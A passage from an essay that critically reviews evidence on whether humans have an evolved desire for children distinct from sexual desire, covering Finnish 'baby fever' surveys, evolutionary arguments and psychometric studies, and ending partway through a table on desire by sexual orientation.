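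It is unclear how much of the wish for children comes from these benefits. Caplan, at Bet On It, argues that children were never a good pension, because few parents in pre-modern times lived long enough to collect, and they would have done better to buy land, lend money or hoard it. If so, people who had children must usually have had some other reason. But a herder who could not buy land or lend safely might still have relied on his sons, and a ten-year-old can fetch water long before her parents are old. Parents can also be wrong about how much children will benefit them.

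Caplan also thinks that evolutionary psychology should lead us to expect demand for children to be as resilient as demand for food. Thailand's fall in fertility is hard to reconcile with this. Low (2024), in *A Biologist's Perspective on Human Evolutionary Demography*, describes how secondary education there became the route to a secure job. It was not free, and parents discussed how many children they could afford to put through it. She says that couples went from eight or ten children to about two within roughly ten years. National figures show a slower fall, from about 5.6 births per woman in 1970 to about 2.1 in 1990, but this is still far too fast for genetic change to explain. Whatever had made Thai couples want large families quickly stopped doing so when children became expensive. Most couples still had one or two, even though each child now cost more than ever.

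Adoption also helps separate the motives for wanting children. In parts of West Africa, parents often send an older child to live with relatives, who may want help around the house. In much of Oceania, couples without children commonly adopt from relatives who have several, often when the child is very young. A couple who adopt an infant must feed and carry the child for years before it can do useful work. They may still want an heir or support in old age, but labour is an unlikely motive.

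### Whether women's wishes could have affected births

Aarssen and Altman argue that men largely controlled women's fertility through most of history, so selection had little chance to favour a "parenting drive" in women or to remove a preference for having no children. Selection could shape men's preferences, they argue, because men were free to act on them.

Some of the Australian evidence supports this account. Besides marrying girls before puberty, men lent their wives to trading partners and exchanged them at ceremonies. But the same literature describes women making their own choices about sex and contraception. On Cape York, women used certain plants as contraceptives, believing that they closed the passage and kept semen out. Among the Tiwi, wives took lovers so often that husbands could not be sure they had fathered their wives' children.

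Women's use of contraceptive plants is good evidence that they wanted to prevent pregnancy, but not that they succeeded. If the plants did not work, the women who used them had as many children as other women, and selection could not have favoured either group. Infanticide certainly worked, and a mother could sometimes commit it without her husband's agreement. Low lists it, along with the spacing of births, among the staples of early evolutionary research on human families. A mother who gave up a badly timed newborn could end up with more surviving children. But she made that decision after the birth, so selection could have acted on mothers' feelings towards their newborns without producing any wish for future children.

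Men may also have had less control over women for much of the human past than Aarssen and Altman suppose. The zoologist Lucy Cooke, quoted in Energy Skeptic's *The myriad ways females play a role in evolution*, argues that women who gathered their own food were hard to restrict, and that they lost their freedom once men controlled the best food. This can't be true of all foragers, because Aboriginal Australians were hunter-gatherers and the men had considerable power over marriage. But Cooke's argument is a reason to doubt that women everywhere were powerless for hundreds of thousands of years.

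Selection doesn't need women to have had much control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gene variant strengthens the wish for a child and that its carriers leave 1% more surviving children. In the simplest model, the ratio of this variant to the alternative grows by 1% each generation. To go from one copy in a hundred to one in two, the ratio must rise from 1/99 to 1, which takes n generations, where

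1.01ⁿ = 99

This gives n ≈ 460, or about 13,000 years at 28 years per generation. Chance could eliminate the variant early on, and its advantage would have to persist as conditions changed. Still, Aarssen and Altman's conclusion requires women's preferences to have made almost no difference to fertility, which is a stronger claim than that men *largely* controlled it.

Another difficulty for their argument is that daughters inherit genes from their fathers. If men who wanted children had more of them, their daughters would tend to want children too, unless the genes involved affected only men. Aarssen and Altman do suggest that how many children a man had depended much more on his sex drive than on any wish to be a parent. If that is right, selection for the wish was weak in men as well, and daughters had little of it to inherit from their fathers.

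Caplan says that people could have sex without reproducing as soon as they understood conception. If so, those who wanted only sex could have avoided having children, for example by withdrawal, and those who also wanted children would have left more descendants.

Nobody knows when people first understood conception. Peter Watson cites the archaeologist David Lewis-Williams as suggesting that people did not fully understand birth even at Çatalhöyük, a settlement in Turkey from about 9,000 years ago. This is speculation, because the villagers left no writing. Even such a late date would leave some 320 generations for a desire for children to evolve. A genetic variant with a 2% reproductive advantage could rise in frequency from 1% to 50% in about 230 generations.

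Knowledge of conception alone would not have been enough to prevent births. Withdrawal depends on the man, and a wife whose husband wanted sons could not insist on it. The couple also had to care more about avoiding a child than about having sex in the usual way. Malinowski reported that the Trobrianders used no contraception, while women on Cape York tried to. The opportunity for selection to favour a wish for children may therefore have varied considerably between societies, even those that understood conception equally well.

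## Surveys and interviews on the longing for a baby

Since the 2000s, researchers in Finland have asked people directly how it feels to want a child. The Trobriand Islanders who spoke of asking spirits for a baby were explaining a belief about the dead, and nobody asked them about this feeling. Much of the Finnish research is by Rotkirch, who directs population research at Väestöliitto, the Family Federation of Finland. Finns have an everyday word for baby longing, *vauvakuume*, which means "baby fever".

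### What the longing feels like

In 2007 Rotkirch published an article in the *Journal of Evolutionary Psychology* that drew on Finnish women's accounts of the longing. Salon's *I've got "baby fever"* quotes women who described "a painful longing in my whole being" and "unbelievable aching". Some women felt that their arms were empty or that their breasts had become sensitive and hard. Salon calls these women interview subjects, but Rotkirch told the magazine that all the studies so far had used written texts or questionnaires, so the accounts were probably written. The accounts are good evidence of how the longing feels to women who have it, but they don't show how many women do.

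The longing these women describe is clearly distinct from a desire for sex, but it is harder to separate from infant attraction, because a woman with "empty arms" might feel better after holding her sister's baby.

Some women had felt the longing on and off since their early teens, while others first felt it in their late twenties. Rotkirch says it seems to be strongest in the late twenties, which is earlier than the popular idea of a biological clock suggests. It usually began when a woman was healthy and happy with her partner, and so could in theory have had a child, but something stood in the way, such as other plans, trouble conceiving or a partner who didn't want a baby.

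Sensible planning does not easily explain a longing that conflicts with a woman's own plans. But obstacles might be so common in these accounts for another reason. A woman who wants a baby and faces no obstacle can stop using contraception, and she may become pregnant before her wish grows into a longing. When Salon's writer, Tracy Clark-Flory, was about 28, she began to cry at a television commercial with a newborn in it, although she was nowhere near ready for a child. She concluded that the feeling was so acute because she could not act on it. If she is right, obstacles can turn an ordinary wish into a longing, wherever the wish came from.

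Rotkirch thought the longing was more than a response to social pressure. She told Salon that there was evidence of a "hormonal underpinning" and that social factors such as education and income had little influence. The psychologist Gary Brase also told the magazine that people's beliefs about gender roles did not strongly predict the longing.

This evidence for an evolved desire is weaker than it may seem. Comparing Finns by education and income is a good test only if the pressure to have children differs between those groups. Texts and questionnaires also cannot measure hormones. The physical sensations suggest that the body is involved, but homesickness can also make people feel ill, even though nobody inherits a longing for a particular town.

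In the 2007 article, Rotkirch suggested that the longing was a by-product of hormonal changes that evolved to prepare women for motherhood. She argued that women in the past would normally have been pregnant and looked after infants by their early twenties. In a woman who has done neither, the same changes might produce a longing. Falling in love, settling down with a partner, spending time with infants or getting older could trigger these changes. She later told Salon that her "informed guess" was that baby fever helps to time births, which would make it an adaptation rather than a by-product.

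The two suggestions are difficult to combine. If nearly all women in the past were mothers by their early twenties, few would have been childless in their late twenties, so selection had little chance to favour a longing for a first child that began at that age. Rotkirch herself calls baby fever "very new" as a cultural phenomenon, because people now mature earlier and have children later, so they spend more years fertile but childless. The timing hypothesis would work better for later births, since a longing that returned once a toddler could walk might have helped a mother space her children well.

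### How many people have felt it

In a survey by Rotkirch, 78% of women and 58% of men said they had experienced a strong desire for a child of their own. Caplan gives figures by age in a post at Econlib (2010), apparently from the same survey, in which 1,560 Finns answered the question "Have you felt a strong wish to have your own child?" Among people in their twenties, more than two thirds of the women but fewer than half of the men had felt it. Among those in their thirties, 86% of the women and 70% of the men had. Women were over three times as likely as men to say they felt it often.

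People in their thirties have had more time to feel the longing at least once, so their higher figures do not show that it is stronger at that age. The question is also mildly worded, and Salon points out that it seems to measure a general desire for children as much as a sudden, acute longing, so the 78% may include many women who never felt such a longing.

Caplan infers that most men would give up having children if offered enough in return, and that most women would not. The survey cannot support this, because nobody asked the respondents what they would give up. A man who has longed for a child only once may want one more firmly than a woman who has often had a passing urge.

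In *Baby longing and men's reproductive motivation* (2012), Rotkirch, Basten and colleagues used Finnish surveys to study men in particular. More men than women said they had never longed for a child, and fewer said they had longed for one frequently. The researchers regard this as a difference of degree, writing that men may experience a "slight rise of temperature" if not the full fever (quoted by the journalist Lauren Vinopal).

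In *Posedlí touhou po dítěti?*, Rabušic, Chromková Manea and Bukvaiová (2014) repeated Rotkirch's research with a representative sample of Czechs. They found a similar pattern, with 75% of women and 53% of men saying they had felt baby fever. The pattern is therefore not unique to Finland, but results from two European countries with low birth rates don't show that it is universal.

Most theories of the longing can explain why it is more common in women. If it helps to time births, it should be stronger in women because a badly timed pregnancy is more dangerous for them. If it comes from tenderness towards infants, it should be stronger in whichever sex is more tender. And if people learn it, girls are given more dolls and are asked more often when they will have a baby. But more than half of the men also reported a strong desire for a child, which is harder to reconcile with the view that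 the longing comes from hormonal changes that prepare a woman's body for pregnancy. Those changes cannot be the only cause.

### Whether the longing comes before the decision

Demographers often describe childbearing as a sequence in which lasting traits shape desires, desires shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. If baby longing drives reproduction, it should come early in this sequence. Rotkirch and colleagues found that it can appear at several points. A small minority of men first felt it in their youth. More often, it was one of the desires men had before the couple began trying for a baby. About a third of the men said they first felt it only when already trying.

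For these men, the longing cannot explain why the couple started trying for a baby. Rotkirch and colleagues suggest that it may instead sustain "proceptive behaviour" (behaviour aimed at conceiving) and prepare a man for fatherhood. A couple hoping for a baby might keep having sex when they would otherwise have lost interest, so the longing could have affected births in the past. Trying for something and having to wait for it may also make people want it more, just as job applicants often want the job more by the day of the interview without having a special mechanism for wanting jobs.

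Men's longing was related to their marital status, how many partners they had lived with or married, and whether they intended to have children. It was unrelated to their education or economic position. A steady relationship may prompt the longing, but men who want children may also be more inclined to marry, and a survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Finnish women reported more often than Finnish men that their longing had led to a child. Rotkirch and colleagues conclude that women's longing has slightly more influence than men's on what couples do, especially when they already have children. In the Czech survey, people who had felt baby fever tended to have more children, and this link was stronger in men. The two results may not conflict, because the Finns were judging what had caused a birth, whereas the Czech researchers compared the number of children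 people had with whether they had felt the longing. Fathers might also be more likely than childless men to remember a longing, since it makes a good story to tell about their child.

Another survey found that longing for a child and intending to have one do not always go together. Miettinen and Rotkirch (2008), in *Milloin on lapsen aika?* ("When is it time for a child?"), posted questionnaires to 7,000 Finns aged 25 to 44 who had no more than one child under 18 living at home. About 44% replied. Childless men were the least likely to answer, and graduates and couples were overrepresented. Some people who had never felt a strong longing still intended to have a first or second child. Longing without intention was rarer, but a quarter of the childless respondents who did not plan to have children had longed for one.

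Miettinen and Rotkirch also identified a voluntarily childless group, who had no children, planned none, and gave zero as their own ideal number. They made up 9% of the childless respondents, or about 100 people, and only three of them had ever felt the longing, so in this group the feeling closely matched the stated preference. Most of the other childless people without plans for children would have liked at least one in ideal circumstances, but their longing had not been enough to overcome the obstacles they faced.

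In the same survey, only about 6% of respondents with partners clearly disagreed with them about having children. This may be why it is difficult to tell whose longing matters more. By the time of the survey, one partner may have persuaded the other, or they may have chosen each other partly because they wanted the same thing.

### What sets it off

Väestöliitto regularly surveys Finns for its Family Barometer reports, and in some years it has asked what was happening when people felt baby fever. According to Rotkirch, respondents have most often said they first felt it while trying for a pregnancy, in their youth, or at no particular time. About one in seven first felt it on falling in love or while in a steady relationship, and a similar share when a friend or relative had a child.

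Rotkirch takes the answers in which people named no clear trigger as a sign that hormones, personality and bodily cues play a part, and that people may be unaware of these influences or forget them. But someone who had gradually learned to want children from parents and stories would also be unable to name a particular moment.

Väestöliitto's *Family barometer questionnaire 2023* (2023) lists new love, a friend's baby, a miscarriage and a life crisis among the possible triggers of the longing for a baby, but not finishing a degree, finding a permanent job or moving to a larger home. A woman whose longing began when her contract became permanent would have had to write this in under "other". The results therefore cannot establish that love and babies are stronger triggers than security, a comparison that would help to distinguish an emotional cue from ordinary planning.

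On social media, people can describe the feeling in their own words, without choosing from a list. In a 2014 study summarised by Rotkirch, Adair and three colleagues analysed Twitter posts with the hashtag #babyfever. Women wrote most of the posts, and most were positive. Most of the positive posts seemed to be about meeting a baby or seeing a picture of one. A minority expressed jealousy, envy or regret, all written by women, especially those not in committed relationships.

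Many of the positive posts may express infant attraction, since a woman can write "#babyfever" under a photograph of her nephew without wanting a child. The envious posts are better evidence of a desire for a child, because finding a nephew adorable gives no reason for envy. Rotkirch interprets them as a sign of reproductive competition among women. A simpler explanation is that a single woman who wants a baby finds it painful to see other people's. The sample contains only people who chose to post publicly about baby fever.

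Seeing babies online may also strengthen the wish for a child. Rotkirch cites a Chinese study in which people who watched more videos of babies had a stronger desire for children, though she thinks this is largely because people who already like babies watch more of the videos. Experiments can avoid this problem. UBC's *Baby fever* (2022) describes one in which young adults who saw happy pictures of parents and children reported a stronger desire for children than those who saw neutral pictures.

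### Births among friends, siblings and colleagues

If other people's babies make people long for their own, births should spread through social networks, and there is a good deal of evidence that they do. Demographers have found that people are typically more likely to have a child after a sibling, friend, neighbour or colleague has one. In a Swedish study mentioned in Salon, women were more likely to have babies soon after their co-workers did.

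But people in the same network often have other things in common. Friends tend to be of similar age and education, so they reach the usual age for having children at about the same time, and colleagues share an employer that may have recently become more generous or more secure. Clark-Flory's longing began when two friends, a relative and a co-worker, nearly all slightly older than she was, announced pregnancies within a couple of months. She could not tell whether their news had affected her or she had simply reached a similar age.

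Even when one birth does lead to another, longing may not be the reason. A woman can learn from her sister that childbirth was bearable, or want her children to grow up with their cousins. She may also notice that her friends now spend their weekends with other parents. Rotkirch recognises that friends provide such information, and adds that a friend with a similar job and ambitions is the best guide to how a child would change one's own life. The network studies counted births, so they cannot show whether a woman had a child because holding her friend's baby made her long for one or because she saw that her friend was coping.

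Rotkirch and two colleagues tested the broader idea of reproductive cues with Finnish records of parents born between 1960 and 1980. They predicted that people would have a first child earlier if a parent or sibling had died, and later if parenthood would cost them more income. Both predictions were correct, and the effects were independent of each other.

The researchers deserve credit for making these predictions in advance, but the result for deaths could be interpreted in several ways. Elsewhere in her account, Rotkirch says that help from relatives encourages childbearing, so the death of a likely grandmother might be expected to delay it. But she also says that losing relatives could favour earlier births, either because their help is lost or because their deaths signal that life is short, and that the data cannot separate these explanations. Grief might also make people value family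 more, and an inheritance might pay for a larger flat. The records show when people had children but not how they felt beforehand.

### The fall since 2007

In her 2026 article, Rotkirch reports that far fewer people in the 2023 Family Barometer than in 2007 said they had ever felt baby fever, although the situations that had first set it off ranked in much the same order. The data are unpublished, and she gives no figure.

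The size of the fall matters, because an answer about one's whole life should change slowly. Sorsa (2023), in *Perhebarometrin julkaisutilaisuus*, a presentation at the launch of the 2023 report, says that the respondents answered in August 2022. Anyone aged 35 to 59 at that time had been between 20 and 44 in 2007, and a person who has once felt the longing cannot later become someone who never has. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of this older group had felt it. If the survey represented all ages from 20 to 59 equally, they would make up five eighths of it and people under 35 the other three eighths. For the overall share to be 50%, the share x among people under 35 would have to satisfy

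⅝ × 70 + ⅜ × x = 50

which gives x ≈ 17. A drop from about 68% in 2007 (the average for men and women in the earlier survey) to 50% would therefore mean that the longing had become rare among young Finns, unless something else had changed as well.

The wording of the question may be one such change. In Caplan's English version, the earlier question was about "a strong wish to have your own child". In Väestöliitto's translation, the later one was about a strong desire to have a child, with "baby fever" added in brackets. The difference may lie only in the translations, but if the Finnish wording changed too, a father who had calmly wanted children could have answered yes to the first question and no to the second. The later respondents had also just considered 29 possible reasons for not having children, then answered questions about the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, which may have made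 them less likely to recall a longing for a child.

If the longing for a baby has really declined, it did so too fast for genetic change to be the cause, but an evolved mechanism could still produce less longing if people encountered fewer of the cues that trigger it. Finns have far fewer children than they did in 2007, so a young Finn today has fewer friends with babies. Each missing birth could then make other births slightly less likely. Young people may also meet more discouragement. Rotkirch describes a growing body of Chinese research on "fertility anxiety", which includes fear of childbirth and of losing one's looks, freedom or identity.

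The stable ranking of the triggers counts slightly against the idea that a shortage of babies is to blame. If fewer people had a friend or relative with a newborn, that trigger should have become less prominent compared with, say, having wanted children since adolescence. Rotkirch says only that the relative prominence of the triggers was "quite similar", so a modest shift is possible. She also says she knows of no study of how people's exposure to babies has changed in an urban society.

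Another possibility is that people learn the longing from others, and fewer people now learn it. Young Finns may hear less talk of baby fever as a normal part of growing up, or may now find the phrase embarrassing. This would also reduce the longing in every situation at once, which fits the stable ranking rather well, but a general change in mood acting on an evolved mechanism would have the same effect.

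The fall in births may also have caused some of the fall in longing. Many people first feel this longing when they are trying for a child, so if fewer people in a generation try, fewer will have felt it. Rotkirch observes that the longing declined as childlessness rose steeply, but this does not show which came first.

Considered wishes for children have declined less in recent years. Sorsa, Lehtonen and Rotkirch (2023), in *Kuka haluaa lapsia 2020-luvulla?* ("Who wants children in the 2020s?"), report that about 85% of Finns aged 20 to 45 would ideally want children or would have wanted them. They combined two surveys, one of which was probably the August 2022 survey, since its questions about the pandemic and the war match. The average ideal was about two children, down from 2.3 in the 2000s. *Birth cohort changes in fertility ideals* (2023) found that differences in social and economic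 circumstances do not explain the change between generations. Most young Finns would still like to have children, including many who have presumably never felt baby fever.

### Whether the name creates the feeling

Having a common word for baby longing may affect how people interpret their own feelings. A woman who feels restless and tearful around babies might call this *vauvakuume* ("baby fever") in Finland but tiredness in a country without such a word, and once she has the word she may watch for further symptoms. The studies in Finland and the Czech Republic cannot rule this out because both used an existing concept of baby fever, and the hashtag study included only people who had chosen the term themselves.

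The Finnish idiom "baby fever" is unlikely to have created the wish for a child, since the Trobriand Islanders had that wish without knowing the idiom. It could have more influence on whether people experience the wish as a bodily urge that comes and goes. Researchers could test this by asking half of a sample about "a strong desire for a child" and the other half about "baby fever", and by collecting descriptions of the wish in languages that have no such term.

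Memory can also make these accounts less reliable. A mother of 55 who says she longed for a baby at 27 knows that she went on to have children, and she may have forgotten the months when she was unsure. It would be more reliable to follow people through the years in which they decide whether to have children, as Miettinen and Rotkirch planned to do for three years with their 2008 respondents. Asking the same people about longing every few months could show whether it rose before a couple stopped using contraception or only afterwards. It could also show whether people who had not been thinking about children longed for a baby more after a sister gave birth.

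## Statistical tests of whether wanting a child and wanting sex vary separately

The Finnish women who wrote about baby longing did not confuse it with a desire for sex, but people can be wrong about where their feelings come from. Researchers can test whether the two desires are separate by measuring both in many people and seeing whether they vary together.

Suppose that a single drive, D, determines how often a person says she wants a baby and how often she says she wants sex:

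baby = a + bD

sex = c + dD

Here b and d are positive, so a stronger drive raises both answers. If men have a stronger drive than women on average, they should score higher on both questions. If women score higher on one question and men on the other, a single drive can't explain the answers.

### Babies, sex, money and fame

Brase and Brase, at Kansas State University, compared the desire for a child with sexual desire in 337 students and 853 people recruited online from the general population. In their first study, they asked 80 students how often they felt baby fever and what made them want a baby more or less. About 250 more students took part in the second. The researchers then used the students' answers to build questionnaires for the online sample, which was older and more varied.

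To separate baby fever from a considered wish for children, they asked how often people felt a bodily desire for "the feel, sight and smell of an infant". According to Live Science, women averaged 4.22 and men 2.69 on a scale from 1 to 9. Both averages are below the midpoint of 5, so most of these students were not constantly craving a baby. Like the Finnish accounts, the answers don't separate the desire for a child from attraction to infants.

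The participants also compared having a baby with having sex, having money and being famous. According to *Ga ga for goo goo*, women wanted a child more often than they wanted sex, and men the reverse. Adair and Brase (2017), in *Power in a social exchange*, found a similar difference in 58 young, childless couples, where women wanted a child more often than men did (2.86 against 2.44) and sex less often (3.44 against 3.78).

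Unlike the women in the earlier research, these women seem to have wanted sex more often than a child. This doesn't affect the test of a single drive, which requires only that one sex want children more often and the other want sex more often. In both studies, women wanted children more often than men did, and men wanted sex more often than women did. However, both differences in the couples were only just statistically significant (p = 0.048 for children and 0.031 for sex). Men may also exaggerate how often they want sex, and women may play it down. That could account for the difference in sexual desire, but a single drive could explain both differences only if women also exaggerated their desire for a baby or men hid theirs.

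To learn whether the women who most want sex are also the women who most want a baby, researchers need the correlation between the two desires within each sex, not just the averages for men and women.

If two desires vary separately, that is evidence that they are different motives in people today, but not that selection favoured either of them. People's desire for money, for example, presumably varies separately from their desire for sex, but money is only a few thousand years old, so few people would conclude that selection favoured a specific desire for it.

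### Age and parenthood

In the online sample, older women reported baby fever less often than younger women, and mothers less often than women without children. Older men reported it more often than younger men. Men and women in their thirties reported it about equally often, and men in their forties reported it more often than women that age. The result for older women is compatible with the Finnish finding that more women in their thirties than in their twenties had felt the longing, because the Finns were asked whether they had ever felt it.

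Sexual desire usually declines with age, according to *Age Effects on Women's and Men's Dyadic and Solitary Sexual Desire*. In men, the desire for a baby therefore seems to increase while sexual desire falls, which is hard to explain if the two are the same. The pattern in women is less clear. Both desires may decline, although Adair and Brase cite research in which women's sexual desire peaks in their early thirties.

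Parenthood also seems to affect the sexes differently. Gary Brase told Time that women, on average, rated their baby fever lower once they were mothers, but men rated theirs higher once they were fathers. *Does Sexual Desire Fluctuate More Among Women than Men?* reviews research in which newly married women's sexual desire declined over about four years, partly because of childbirth, while their husbands' stayed fairly stable. Both desires therefore tend to fall in women who become mothers, though perhaps for different reasons. A mother may want another baby less because she already has one, and want sex less because she is exhausted.

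Brase and Brase compared people of different ages rather than following the same people over time. Most women of 40 have children and most women of 20 don't, so the effects of age and motherhood are hard to separate. The distinction matters for the hypothesis that baby longing helps to time births. If it does, the longing might get stronger in a childless woman of 38, who has little time left to have a child.

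The two desires could be separate even if they rose and fell together, because one might cause the other. *Fertility Desire and Associations with Condomless Sex, Antiretroviral Adherence, and Transmission Potential* provides an example from Kenyan women with HIV whose partners did not have the virus. At visits when the women did not want a child, 52% had abstained from sex in the past week, compared with 43% at visits when they wanted a child and 31% when they intended to have one. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, abstinence was still about a third less common when women intended to have a child than when they didn't want one.

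These women had a strong reason to be careful about sex, so some may have had it because they wanted to conceive. If people in the past also had sex for this reason, the desire for a child could have affected how many children they had. But getting on well with her partner may make a woman want both sex and a baby. Wanting a child was also not enough to make the women try for one. They were least likely to have sex without a condom when they wanted a child but did not yet intend to have one.

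### The Attitude towards Babies Scale

Brase and Brase also wanted to know what raises and lowers the desire for a baby, so they used factor analysis, which groups statements by how people respond to them. If people who agree with one statement usually agree with another, the two probably reflect a shared influence, or "factor". They found three factors, which became the parts of Kansas State University's *Attitude towards Babies Scale (ABS)*. The scale has 24 statements, each rated on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and a person's score on each part is the average of her answers to that part.

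- **Positive exposure** (10 statements) covers pleasant contact with babies and reminders of them, such as "Seeing pregnant women makes me want to have a baby". Other statements are about baby clothes, the smell of babies and watching them on television.
- **Negative exposure** (8 statements) covers crying, tantrums and dirty nappies. It includes "I do not like looking after children".
- **Trade-offs** (6 statements) covers what a baby would cost in money, time, freedom, career and social life. One statement is "Having a baby would destroy my social life".

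Positive and negative exposure are separate dimensions. Many people scored high on both, and Gary Brase described them as very conflicted about children. For example, someone can feel great tenderness toward a sleeping baby and still want to leave the room when it screams.

The couple found that these factors consistently predicted how much a person wanted a baby. For positive exposure, the wording makes this almost inevitable. All ten statements describe something that makes the person want a baby or child, so anyone who agrees with them has already said that she wants one. The same problem affects a few of the negative statements, including one in which the person knows she will never have children. The trade-off statements are less affected, because a woman can believe that a baby would damage her career and still want one badly.

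Brase used the scale again in 2016 to study how positive and negative attitudes towards children relate to reproductive intentions. Measuring intentions is useful because they are closer to behaviour than a passing urge is. But given the overlap in wording, it would be unsurprising if people who score high on positive exposure also intend to have children.

### How the three explanations fared

Brase and Brase compared social learning, misplaced nurturance and signalling as explanations of baby fever, and concluded that the first two had little support as the main cause.

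One test of social learning was whether people with more traditional views of gender roles wanted a baby more often. These views explained little of the variation in how often people wanted one. This counts against the idea that women want babies because they believe a woman's place is in the home. But a woman can reject that belief and still have learned to want children from a happy childhood, or from hearing all her life that she would have them. If everyone in a group of American students had absorbed the same expectation, it would explain none of the differences between them, however strongly it affected them all.

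The evidence supports the misplaced-nurturance account more than the couple's conclusion suggests. If tenderness towards other people's babies makes people want their own, holding a baby should increase the desire for one, and this is what people reported on the positive-exposure items. The experiment that UBC describes also gives the account some support. People's desire for children was 22% stronger after they saw happy family pictures than after they saw neutral ones, apparently because the family pictures increased their empathy.

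A scale that measures tenderness separately from the wish for children is a better test. *The motivational foundations of childbearing* found a correlation of 0.54 between people's attitudes to having children and their scores for care and tenderness towards children in general, so the two measures share about 29% of their variation. Tenderness seems closely related to the wish for children, but plenty of people have much more of one than the other. The correlation doesn't show which causes the other, and planning to have children may make people more interested in them.

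The desire for a baby depends on encouraging and discouraging experiences and on practical drawbacks. This is the evidence for the signalling hypothesis, but tenderness combined with sensible planning could produce the same pattern.

Adair and Brase's study of couples offers a small test of the timing idea, which implies that a secure relationship should strengthen the desire for a baby. Engaged and married people instead reported weaker positive desires for a child than people who were dating, and stronger desires not to have one. This is not strong evidence against the hypothesis, because only about a fifth of the sample were engaged or married. The study also excluded parents, so it may have missed married people who had wanted a baby soon and already had one.

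The data therefore could not separate the three explanations. McAllister and colleagues similarly criticize most research on the psychology of fertility because it looks for correlations and cannot identify causes. A study that followed the same people over time and measured their tenderness as well as their longing would be more informative.

### Parental care and lust

Other researchers have started with a list of motives that evolution might have produced and tested whether people's answers fall into the same groups. For *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives*, Robert Aunger and two colleagues wrote ten statements for each of 15 proposed motives, and 510 people in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with them. The motives included Lust, with statements such as "The sheer pleasure of sex is one of life's great rewards", and Nurture, with statements about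 a child's smile, the importance of being a parent, and the satisfaction of keeping a child safe.

Lust and Nurture came out as separate factors with a correlation of −0.061, which means that they shared less than half of one per cent of their variation. Knowing how much someone enjoyed sex told the researchers almost nothing about how much she enjoyed caring for children. Love, meaning the wish to keep a long-term partner, was moderately related to both. People who valued having a partner tended to be keener on sex and also fonder of caring for children. (The table of correlations makes this hard to see, because high scores on the Lust and Love factors stand for less lust and less love.)

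These figures come from a statistical model that did not fit the answers very well. The researchers had set targets of at least 0.9 on an index of fit and no more than 0.08 on an index of error. The full model scored 0.317 and 0.138. Dropping a motive called Comfort improved the scores to 0.736 and 0.088, which still missed both targets. Keeping only the three best statements for each motive lowered the error to 0.063, but the index of fit was still too low, at 0.866. The list of 14 motives is therefore doubtful. The separation of Lust from Nurture is easier to believe, because the statements within each group correlated strongly and the two groups correlated only weakly with each other.

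Nurture, however, is different from the desire for a child. Almost a quarter of the respondents were 65 or older, and a grandfather who loves looking after children may have no wish to father another. The study supports a distinction between sexual desire and parental care, but even people who deny a separate desire for children would accept that distinction.

The Parental Care and Tenderness questionnaire, which asks people such things as whether they want to hold newborns and whether they would hurt someone who threatened a child, has the same limitation. Castelli, Garau and Carraro (2023), in *Parenting motives*, gave an Italian version to 946 people and found that nurturance and protectiveness were only moderately correlated, at 0.29. Women scored higher than men on nurturance (4.03 against 3.65 out of 5), but there was no reliable difference in protectiveness. So even care for children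 may involve more than one motive. Castelli and colleagues also cite research in which prompting parental feelings, with cute photographs of children or thoughts of being a parent, reduced people's interest in short-term sexual relationships.

### From motivation to birth

The American researcher Warren Miller set out the demographic sequence from traits to behaviour in 1994. It begins with childbearing motivation, a person's standing disposition to feel positively or negatively about having children. This disposition gives rise to desires, such as wanting two children and wanting the first before 30. Intentions differ from desires because they also depend on money, health and what a partner wants. A man may like the idea of fatherhood all his life, start wanting a child at 25, intend to have one only at 33, when his partner agrees, and become a father at 35.

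Sexual desire is not one of the first three steps in Miller's sequence. It can help people carry out an intention to conceive, and it can also produce a child nobody intended. According to Dragan et al. (2020), Miller thought that childbearing motivation formed as a person's biological characteristics interacted with her experiences. Twin studies can estimate how much genetic differences contribute to this motivation, but the sequence is compatible with any of the rival answers.

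Desire for children and intention to have them can diverge. AJMC's *Desire vs Intent to Have Children in Women With Reproductive Health Conditions* (2026) describes American survey data on women who had not been sterilised or diagnosed as infertile. More than a fifth had a diagnosed reproductive health condition. Their measured desire for children was 34% higher than other women's, but among the women who wanted children, measured intention to become pregnant was 35% lower in those with a diagnosis. Researchers who asked only about intentions would have concluded that women with a diagnosis cared less about having children.

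People also want children for many reasons. Tartakovsky and Mizrahi (2025), in *What do we need kids for?*, asked 1,122 childless Israeli Jews aged 18 to 35 to rate the importance of 70 reasons, which the researchers had sorted into 13 kinds. Twelve of the 13 fell into four clusters. The other kind, proving oneself, lay midway between life enrichment and authority.

| Cluster | Kinds of motivation | Example | Average importance |
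|---|---|---|---|
| Life enrichment | Personal growth, mastering the challenges of parenting, enjoying the child, nurturance | "To enjoy touching, holding, and cuddling my child" | 0.78 |
| Perpetuity | Continuity, contribution to humankind | "To continue the family line" | 0.06 |
| Preservation | Strengthening the in-group, fulfilling religious obligations | "To fulfill god's commandment to multiply" | −1.01 |
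| Authority | Controlling the other, social recognition, yielding to social pressure, ensuring support | "To be respected in society as a head of the family" | −1.13 |

The scores are relative to each person's own average, so a negative score means that the person considered those reasons less important than their others. Both sexes ranked life enrichment first. Its items about touching and cuddling one's own child resemble the feelings that Finns describe as baby fever. Perpetuity, which came second, is close to the "legacy drive" that Aarssen and Altman proposed.

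Tartakovsky and Mizrahi emphasise that the clusters conflict. For example, people who rated life enrichment highly tended to rate authority low, with a correlation of −0.66. Part of this conflict comes from the scoring method, because each score is relative to the person's own average, so anyone above it on some reasons must be below it on others.

The number 13 is also partly the researchers' choice, because they sorted the reasons to match an existing theory of human values. *Psychological fertility motivations and short-term fertility plans among partnered Chinese adults* distinguishes only three kinds: emotional fulfilment, traditional usefulness and family responsibility. Earlier research with the same Chinese survey had found two. The length of these lists therefore doesn't show how many separate mechanisms the mind has. People may also give reasons that sound respectable, and few would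 admit to wanting a child who will obey them. In Israel, only about 4% of young people say they don't want children, so many may never have needed a reason to want them.

### The desire for children by sexual orientation

If the wish for a child depended on sexual desire for the opposite sex, it should be rare among gay men and lesbians, and among asexual people, who feel no sexual attraction to others. In *Motives for desiring children among individuals of different sexual–romantic orientations*, Widmer, Knabben and colleagues (2023) surveyed 641 adults without children, whom they recruited through social media, personal contacts and queer organisations in Switzerland.

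| Orientation | People surveyed | Wanted a child | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heterosexual | 230 | 193 | 84% |
| Pansexual and panromantic (attracted to people of any gender) | 55 | 37 | 67% |
| Gay or lesbian, both sexually and romantically | 159 | 93 | 58% |
| Bisexual | 64 | 37 | 58% |
| Asexual | 84 | 25 | 30% |

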